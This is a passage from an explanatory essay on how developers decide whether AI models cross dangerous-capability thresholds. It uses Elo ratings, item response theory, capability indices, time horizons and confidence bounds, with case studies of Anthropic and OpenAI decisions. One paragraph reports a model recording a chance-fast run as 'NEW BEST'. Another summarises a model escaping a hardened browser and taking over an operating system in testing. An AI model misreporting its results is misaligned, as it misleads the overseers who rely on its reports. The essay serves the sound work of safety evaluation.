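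The rating also depends on choices with no obvious right answer. Contests often reward speed, so the evaluator has to decide what submission time to assign to a model that answers in seconds. If counting its real speed moved the model from 150th to 80th place, its rating would rise to about 2010. Old contest problems and their solutions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case its place overstates how well it would do on new problems.

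In chess, a language model's rating also depends on how the evaluator treats illegal moves. Suppose the model attempts an illegal move in 20% of its games and would win 60% of all games if the evaluator let it try again. If an illegal move instead loses the game at once, and the model wins 60% of the remaining games, its win rate falls to 48%. The two rules give ratings 84 points apart.

Using a chess program as a stand-in for people also assumes that matchup effects are small. A strong program set to play at 1500 may play excellent moves with occasional blunders, whereas a person rated 1500 makes many smaller mistakes. A language model that exploits blunders well would get a higher rating from games against the program than from games against people. To check for this, the evaluator would need some games against people, but far fewer than they would need to rate the model from those games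 alone.

The main weakness is that few dangerous abilities have a public rating list. A Codeforces rating of 2000 describes a person's skill at short programming puzzles. A good programmer may know nothing about attacking networks, so the rating doesn't establish where on that scale a person becomes able to attack a power grid. There is no comparable list for making biological weapons, and running contests to create one would be dangerous.

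### A reference model already judged safe

A developer can avoid placing the threshold on a numerical scale by comparing a new model with one that has already undergone a risk assessment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI, uses a version of this idea. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* exempts some models from part of the usual procedure because it treats them as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

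A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the provider's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

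The new model then has to pass a comparison with that reference:

1. The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference's scores. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
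3. No known difference between the two models, for example in their abilities or safeguards, could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

The provider makes this comparison separately for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. If a model passes, it doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and the provider doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

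The code requires the new model's score on every relevant benchmark to be low enough. It does not require head-to-head comparisons with the reference model. An overall Elo rating could not replace these scores, because a model can have a lower rating than the reference and still be much better at biology.

Requiring a new model to score no higher on any benchmark is strict if taken literally. Suppose a provider compares a new model with an equally capable one on ten independent benchmarks. The new model will lead on about half of them by chance, and the probability that it leads on none is only 0.1%. If the provider ignores leads smaller than two standard errors, the new model passes 79% of the time. But a new model that is truly better by one standard error on every benchmark also passes 18% of the time.

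The code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error. This has the opposite effect, because providers then need evidence that the new model is not more capable, and failing to find a difference isn't such evidence. Pairwise comparisons could provide that evidence. If two models are equally strong, a developer needs about 300 direct comparisons for an 80% chance of showing, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the new one leads by less than 50 Elo points. Showing that it leads by less than 20 points takes about 1,900 comparisons.

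On a plain reading, the code prevents a provider from approving a long series of models by comparing each one with its slightly weaker predecessor. Ten steps of 20 points would otherwise add up to 200 points. A model that relied on the exemption has not been through the full assessment, so it can't serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

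The weaker point is how a model becomes a reference. For an older model, the first condition requires only that it was on sale by July 2025, which doesn't measure its abilities. The other two conditions still apply, but the provider may never have tested the model's dangerous abilities thoroughly.

A model that is no more capable than a safe one, and has safeguards as good, is probably safe, but a more capable model might be dangerous or might still be far from the threshold. To narrow this down, a developer needs a second reference model that is known to be dangerous. If the strongest model judged safe is rated 1450 and the weakest one judged dangerous is rated 1600, the threshold lies somewhere between those ratings. A target model rated 1560 then can't be classified, however many votes the developer collects.

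The exemption is therefore most useful for a company's smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a provider that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the provider can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can use that result for the other two. For a new frontier model that scores above every predecessor, the provider has no reference model to rely on.

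### Tasks of known difficulty

Instead of other models, evaluators can use test items as the fixed points of the scale. Item response theory (IRT) does this with a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

P(model solves item) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings, but each item is a specific task. If one of the tasks is taking over a particular kind of server, a developer can set the threshold at that task's difficulty, and the threshold will still refer to the same task when the numbers on the scale change.

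IRT can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its full score, which cut testing by 97% to 99%. They also found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how readily a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These factors describe how safely models behave, not what they can do, but the finding suggests that one number may not be enough to describe capability either.

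*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, notes that two models with equal accuracy can receive different IRT ability estimates. For example, if two items have difficulty zero but discriminations of 2 and 0.5, a model that solves only the first gets an estimated ability of 0.86, and a model that solves only the second gets −0.86. A threshold at zero would separate the two models even though each answered one item correctly. This separation is sensible if the discriminations are right, since the first item is better evidence of ability, but any error in the discriminations carries over to the threshold claim.

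Item difficulties are usually estimated too, from the results of other models. A 2024 tutorial, *Item Response Theory for NLP*, describes the resulting circularity, in which the measured ability of one AI system depends on the abilities of the others. It calls the problem critical in adversarial testing, where people choose items because current models fail them. A new item's difficulty is unknown until enough models have been tested on it.

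Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well item response theory works on the kind of data AI benchmarks produce. Psychologists developed the standard tools for exams with many test-takers, a moderate number of questions and abilities spread fairly regularly. AI benchmarks have few models and many more items, and the models' abilities often form clusters. The researchers used realistic items and abilities from six well-known benchmarks to simulate results under 18,000 conditions, so they knew the true values, and compared four ways of estimating them. The classical methods could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item difficulties, especially when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

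Testing only a few models gives an imprecise estimate of an item's difficulty. If evaluators know the models' abilities exactly, the discrimination is 1, and 20 models each try an item once with a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.45 units, or 78 Elo points. With five such models, it is about 155 points. These errors partly cancel in an average over many items, but not when a single item marks the threshold. The hardest and most dangerous tasks are also the ones that the fewest models have any success on.

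### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. If some models were tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their scores link the two, which puts models that never shared a test on one scale. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of saturated tests because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models improve.

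The index has two anchors. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study that uses the index to audit academic papers about AI, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to them. If θS and θG are the estimated abilities of Sonnet and GPT-5, a model with ability θ therefore scores

130 + 20 × (θ − θS) / (θG − θS)

Two anchors fix the scale's zero and the size of its unit. But whenever Epoch adds data and refits the index, the estimated distance between the anchors can change, which stretches or compresses the whole scale.

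Suppose Sonnet has an ability of 0, GPT-5 has 2, and a new benchmark raises GPT-5's estimate to 2.1. These two models are the anchors, so their scores stay fixed by definition. The score of a model with ability 1 falls from 140 to 139.5, and the score of a model with ability 4 falls from 170 to 168.1, even though neither model has changed. The shift grows with distance from the anchors, so the scores of the strongest new models move most.

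A refit can also change the estimated ability of the model itself. Suppose a model scores 142.3 before a refit and 142.7 after it. The difference is only 2% of the distance between the anchors and would hardly matter to anyone studying the general trend, but if the threshold were 142.5, the model would have crossed it without changing. A developer who uses such an index should therefore recalculate the threshold with each refit, for instance by defining it as the score of a particular frozen model.

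The benchmarks behind the index cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge, writing and tasks a model carries out as an independent agent. A high score shows broad competence, but no point on the index marks where a model becomes able to help with a weapon. Transferring a threshold from one general scale to another is also difficult. *Frontier Lag* converted a cutoff for gaps between models from Epoch's index to Arena's ratings by choosing the gap at the same percentile of the papers it examined, which came to 94.7 Elo points. This is a reasonable way to check whether the audit's results depend on the scale, but it preserves the cutoff's percentile rather than a level of ability.

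### Time horizons

METR's time horizon takes the difficulty of a task from outside the models' results, by measuring how long skilled people need for it. METR fits a curve for each model to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form,

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. A new model in the data does not change the horizon of an old one, because human working time determines the difficulty. Corrections to the human times or changes to the set of tasks can still change it.

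The unit is easy to understand, but readers can easily misread a four-hour horizon as meaning that the model can do any four-hour task. If β is 0.7, the same model has the following horizons at other success rates.

| Required chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 10% | 35 hours |

The relevant row depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily try again may need only a 10% chance of success, while someone who gets one attempt, or who relies on the model for a dangerous chemical process, may need 99%.

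*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI testing company Irregular, proposes much the same method for security tests. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each one several times, plot the success rate against difficulty and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular doesn't treat this level alone as a threshold. A separate analysis of how an attack would work has to establish which combination of abilities makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails to chosen victims poses little risk of attacking a large corporate network by itself, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic skill at exploiting software flaws and moving between computers.

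No scale can supply that analysis, which is part of the fifth premise. Test items make it easier because the analyst can look at a task and consider whether an attacker would need to do it. The analyst could learn little about this from a model's Elo rating of 1560.

The method also becomes unreliable when a model completes nearly all the tasks, because the curve then has no lower half to fit. The estimated horizon becomes as uncertain as the rating of a model that won 20 comparisons out of 20. Adding longer tasks is slow, because somebody has to spend days or weeks completing each one to establish how long it takes.

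### Contests beyond human level

Several proposed evaluations would still work after models surpass the people who write the tests. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals that models are compared against in GDPval with increasingly strong models, and argue that this leaves the win rate with no upper limit. In Henniger and Poesia's puzzle duels, the problems can also become harder as the models improve.

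Changing the opponents solves only part of GDPval's problem, because human graders still make mistakes. Suppose that one of the two pieces of work in each comparison is always better, and that each expert identifies it with the same probability, independently of the others. If two experts agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A model that did better work than the professionals on every task would then win only 82% of its comparisons with them, which is a lead of about 270 Elo points. An even better model could not score higher.

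Ratings can continue past that limit when models are compared with other models. Suppose the first of three successive models led the professionals by 150 points, and each later model led its predecessor by the same amount. The third would be rated 450 points above the professionals and should beat a professional 93% of the time. The graders could never confirm this, because their own mistakes keep the win rate below 82%. The 450-point lead assumes that leads add up along the chain. The ratings show that each model did better than the last by the graders' standards, but their connection to professional work weakens with every step.

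Contests with automatic checking need no human graders, but they cover only problems whose answers a program can verify. They also reward some advantages that have little to do with ability. For example, a model can multiply two large primes and challenge its opponent to find the factors. It knows the answer because it made the problem, and an equally capable opponent will fail. Rules can forbid known tricks like this, but stronger models may find new ones.

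A contest could do without correct answers by rewarding a model for writing questions on which the other models disagree. It would then need no examiner and could in principle separate models at any level. But models can also disagree because a question has trick wording or asks about something only its author knows. Even a perfect ranking would only compare models with each other, and the same comparison can fit very different levels of ability, as the 90% win rate fits three.

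Chess has already reached this stage. The strongest programs have ratings hundreds of points above the best human's, and those ratings come almost entirely from games between programs. They reliably predict which program will win, but nobody can say what a further 100 points would allow a program to do, apart from beating the previous one 64% of the time. Nobody needs to know this in chess, but a developer setting a safety threshold at that level would, and could find out only by testing what the model can do outside the contest.

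## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

The sixth premise of a threshold claim is that the estimate lies beyond the threshold by more than the total error. Suppose the first five premises hold, and the target model wins 58% of its comparisons with a frozen reference model that is exactly at the threshold. This gives it a lead of 56 Elo points. Whether this lead shows that the target has crossed the threshold depends on the size of the error and on how the developer decides from an uncertain estimate.

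### Three possible verdicts

The evidence can show that the target has crossed the threshold, show that it has not, or leave the question open. To claim a crossing, the developer needs even the lowest plausible lead to be above zero. A one-sided 95% bound gives that lowest lead:

lower bound = estimated lead − 1.645 × standard error

Over many tests, this lower bound exceeds the true lead only 5% of the time. The developer can claim that the target has *not* crossed the threshold only if the upper bound, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, is below zero. If zero lies between the two bounds, the evidence is inconclusive.

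| Target's wins | Matchup and judge error | Total standard error | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 of 100 | none | 35 | −2 | 114 | cannot be placed |
| 232 of 400 | none | 18 | 27 | 85 | crossed |
| 232 of 400 | 30 | 35 | −1 | 113 | cannot be placed |
| 42 of 100 | none | 35 | −114 | 2 | cannot be placed |
| 168 of 400 | none | 18 | −85 | −27 | not crossed |

If a model wins 58 of 100 comparisons against a reference model at the threshold, the lower bound on its win rate is just under 50%, so the developer cannot claim that the model has crossed the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold would win 58 or more out of 100 about 7% of the time. With the same win rate over 400 comparisons, the lower bound rises to about 54%, or 27 rating points above the threshold, and the developer can make the claim.

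These bounds allow only for sampling error. Suppose matchup effects add an error of 25 points and the judge's mistakes add 17, which combine to about 30. The total standard error is then √(17.6² + 30²), or about 35 points. This lowers the lower bound to about −1, so the claim fails again.

More comparisons with the same reference would barely help. Even 40,000 would raise the lower bound only to about 7 points. Dividing the original 400 among four references at the threshold would raise it to about 11 points, if the matchup effects were independent.

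This calculation assumes the judge's error is equally likely to help or harm the target. If the developer knows that the judge favours the target's long answers, it should correct the estimate instead of only widening the bounds.

### Why a failed test does not show safety

A target that wins 42 of 100 comparisons looks weaker than the reference, but its upper bound is about 2 points above the threshold. The developer cannot rule out that the target has crossed it, even before allowing for matchup effects.

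Finding no evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is much weaker than showing that it has not, and a poor test is more likely to find no evidence. If the target's true lead is 56 points, a test with 100 comparisons would fail to show the crossing about half the time. A test with 25 comparisons would need at least 18 wins to show it and would fail 89% of the time. A developer who treated such a failure as proof of safety could get the desired result by testing less. If the developer must instead show that the upper bound is below the threshold, testing less makes the safety claim harder to establish.

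Raman and colleagues suggest that, in experiments measuring how much a model helps people cause harm, developers could require either the average effect or the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the threshold. The second rule is much stricter, because a model exactly at the threshold would pass a test of the average half the time. They add that if the interval overlaps the threshold, developers should do more work with a larger sample. That is good advice when most of the error comes from sampling, but a larger sample would not remove the 30 points in the example.

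### The best of several variants

The bounds also assume that the developer tested one model once. If it tests several variants and reports the highest rating, that rating is partly due to luck, as with the private variants on Arena. If ten equally strong variants each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

The table assumes independent errors. Its third column shows how often at least one variant appears to have crossed the threshold when all of them are exactly at it.

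| Equal variants | Average inflation of the best rating | Chance of at least one false crossing | Multiplier that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 6 points | 10% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 12 points | 23% | 2.33 |
| 10 | 15 points | 40% | 2.58 |
| 20 | 19 points | 64% | 2.81 |

The simplest correction is to pick the best variant and rate it again using only new comparisons, so that the luck that helped it get selected doesn't affect its new rating. If new comparisons are too expensive, the developer can divide the permitted 5% by the number of variants and use the larger multiplier in the last column. If sampling were the only error, the target that won 232 of 400 comparisons would still have a lower bound of about 11 points after a correction for ten variants. Subtracting 15 points from the best rating is worse because it assumes that the variants are equally strong.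 If one is better, the subtraction removes some of its real lead.

A developer can claim that *none* of the ten variants has crossed the threshold without this correction, provided that every variant's upper bound is below the threshold. If a variant has crossed, its upper bound has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. Reporting only the weakest variant's rating would understate the risk by the same 15 points.

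AI models can make this mistake in their own work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, describes an example. After speeding up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. Its notes gave a stable median of 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a time of 7.473, about two standard deviations faster, as "NEW BEST". The fastest of 160 identical runs would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations faster than average, so that time was no evidence of an improvement.

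Some differences between variants are not due to chance. On one of Anthropic's code-optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold (the software through which a model uses its tools) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with forty, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the forty-hour mark. If an attacker could build the better scaffold, the higher result is the relevant one, though the developer should still confirm it with a new run.

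Human reference points can have the same selection problem. For an RNA sequence design task, Anthropic set one reference point at the top human participant's score. The top score tends to rise with the number of people tested, so testing more people would probably have given the same model a higher score to match.

### Repeated tests of one model

A developer is also more likely to announce a false crossing if it checks the results as they come in and can stop early. Suppose the target is exactly at the threshold and the developer calculates the lower bound after every 40 comparisons, up to 400. If the developer stops as soon as the bound is above zero, it will announce a false crossing about 17% of the time, instead of the 5% it would get by checking only once.

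The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of comparisons in advance. Alternatively, it can keep the ten checks and use a multiplier of about 2.27 at each one, which brings the overall rate back to 5%. This multiplier is lower than the 2.58 needed for ten separate variants because successive checks share most of their data.

Retesting can also produce a false claim of safety. A developer who runs ten independent tests on a model at the threshold has a 40% chance of getting at least one whose upper bound is below the threshold, and could publish only that one. Readers can correct for this only if the developer reports every test.

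### The costs of the two errors

The 95% level is a convention, and the right level depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a missed crossing costs r times as much as a false alarm, and p is the probability that the model has crossed. Stronger safeguards are worth imposing when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or in other words when

p > 1/(1 + r)

If the total standard error is 35 points and all leads are treated as equally likely before the test, the rule gives these results.

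| Cost of a missed crossing relative to a false alarm | Probability that justifies safeguards | Estimated lead at which safeguards start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | −58 |
| 99 | 1% | −81 |

A company that adds safeguards unless the 95% upper bound is below the threshold is in effect treating a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it instead waits for the lower bound to rise above the threshold before adding safeguards, it is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed crossing.

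False alarms can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on its model Astra could slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity, and it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Anthropic says in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) that it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce false positives.

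A company can lift most of these restrictions later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a missed crossing. Raman and colleagues point out that a provider can withdraw a model it hosts itself, but nobody can effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public. The cost ratio, and therefore the margin, should be larger for an open-weight release. Raman and colleagues suggest setting thresholds well below human expert level, for instance halfway to it.

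A margin also has to cover progress between tests. If measurement error requires a margin of 58 points and a model in training could gain another 40 before its next test, safeguards should start once its estimated capability reaches 98 points below the threshold. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

Some thresholds already contain a margin. Anthropic says it intends its threshold for automated research to be reached early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, before the acceleration becomes extreme. A model can therefore cross the threshold while catastrophic risk is still low. In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, even though it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

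### Ratings as triggers for fuller tests

A rating is much more useful for choosing which models to test thoroughly than for deciding which ones are dangerous. If a high rating leads only to further tests, a false alarm results only in unnecessary testing, so the developer can set the rating that triggers those tests well below the threshold.

Suppose the developer tests any model whose estimate is at most 58 points below the threshold, and the total standard error is again 35 points. The developer would test a model exactly at the threshold 95% of the time and miss it the other 5%. It would also unnecessarily test a harmless model 100 points below the threshold about 12% of the time.

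Raman and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, in which the developer first runs quick, cheap benchmarks and experts then test any model whose scores suggest a high potential for misuse. They also recommend treating small but detectable gains as a reason to look further, without calling them intolerable in themselves.

The trigger still depends on the fourth premise. The AI judge that underrated the first long-reasoning models in maths would not have set off an alarm about them. Developers should therefore also run full tests at regular intervals and after any major change in training, whatever the rating. A rating that does not set off the trigger supports a claim of safety only if a model could not gain the dangerous ability without its rating rising.

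### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview

A rating played roughly this role when Anthropic decided whether Claude Mythos Preview met its threshold for automated research, which a model could meet by, for example, doubling the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic previously relied on a set of research tasks to show that a model had not crossed the capability threshold. A model that failed the tasks lacked abilities it would probably need to cross it. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human performance marks on all the tasks, as the models just before it had. Anthropic therefore could not use the tasks to rule out a crossing, though the results did not show that one had occurred.

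Anthropic then used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which it fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted the ratings of its leading models over time, fitted one line before a chosen date and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three choices of date, so progress had clearly sped up, possibly by more than a factor of 2.

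Anthropic treats this ratio as a "rule-out measure". If capabilities in general were not accelerating, AI could hardly be accelerating them, but if they are, someone has to find out why. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

1. Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from AI.
2. The slope reflects the work of earlier models and doesn't measure what Mythos Preview will contribute to later ones.
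3. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift.
4. Early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The second reason also limits how well the index can rule out that a threshold has been crossed. Even a perfectly steady trend would not have shown that the newest model was unable to speed up future research.

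Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not cross" the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It based the decision mainly on staff's extensive use of the model, rather than on the index or a benchmark. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing staff, especially senior staff. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold.

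The index alone would not have been enough to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Its error bars were large because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model, and they may still have been too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average of independent scores, that procedure gives intervals only about half as wide as they should be, because any two samples share most of their data. Anthropic's most direct evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold came from the interviews, but it conceded that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

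### An estimate on both sides of two

By autumn the same index gave a result close to the threshold. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so this evidence doesn't show whether the acceleration has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before it included the newest internal models.

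The interval covers the total acceleration from all causes. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If that means 80% of the 0.9 added to the original pace, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. In its April analysis, Anthropic asked whether AI had caused the whole doubling, but its later policy requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part. A change in a threshold's wording can therefore bring a developer closer to crossing it.

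Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure the factor was below 2 in the private version of its August report than in the public one. It wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private evidence supported "cannot be placed", but the public verdict was "has not crossed". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading METR's November report that Anthropic's models appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

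### Decisions by comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic has decided several other cases by comparing a new model with one it had already judged. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). It later found that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the research threshold because it was "less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation".

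This reasoning resembles the European code's use of a safe reference model. Because it uses scores on particular tests, it avoids some of the problems of one overall rating, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the judgment about the reference model. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos Preview, the comparison with Opus 4.8 would not have revealed the error.

The argument is weaker when the new model is about as strong as the reference model. Small gains over many successive models could add up to crossing the threshold. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5's research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, and put Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1. In both cases, Anthropic also gave direct reasons for judging that the model had not crossed the threshold, including that it could not replace Anthropic's researchers.

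Anthropic's decision on biological weapons for Opus 5.5 was more specific. Anthropic had already identified several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on them. The next evaluator can test for these weaknesses, which wouldn't be possible if Anthropic had reported only that the two models score about the same.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

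OpenAI moved Astra from "cannot be placed" to "crossed" in 25 days. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before reaching a final verdict, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all agentic use of it for risky actions.

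On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better on this set than OpenAI's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

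A working attack is stronger evidence of a crossing than any rating, because one genuine success shows that the model can carry out such an attack. It still takes judgement to decide whether the attacks cover enough systems, because the first condition requires "many" critical systems and the examples OpenAI published involve a browser and an operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together and gave no numerical rule.

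Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. In external tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial network, but the testers described their results as a lower bound. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could generate.

None of these decisions used a pairwise rating. The AECI comes closest. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" in that model's system card, so other companies may start to use such ratings too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

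### What a threshold report should state

Outsiders can check a decision only if the developer states the rule and evidence behind it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. With such wording, a company can respond to almost any result with almost any action.

Companies may have good reasons to withhold some details, but they can still say what they withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

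A developer who bases a claim on pairwise comparisons should report at least the following items. The right-hand column fills them in for the target that won 58% of 400 comparisons, with some invented details.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| References and their ratings | One frozen model, which defines the threshold at 0 points |
| Comparisons for each pair | 400, a number fixed in advance, with 232 wins and 168 losses |
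| Variants and tests | One variant, tested once |
| Spread across reference groups | Unknown with only one reference; 25 points assumed from tests of earlier models |
| Check of the judge | An error of 17 points when compared with the measured abilities of earlier models |
| Source of the threshold | Experts saw the reference complete the dangerous task in controlled trials |
| Decision rule | A crossing requires a lower 95% bound above 0, and a claim of safety requires an upper 95% bound below 0; otherwise safeguards apply while fuller tests continue |
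| Result | A lead of 56 points, with bounds of −1 and 113; the target cannot be placed |
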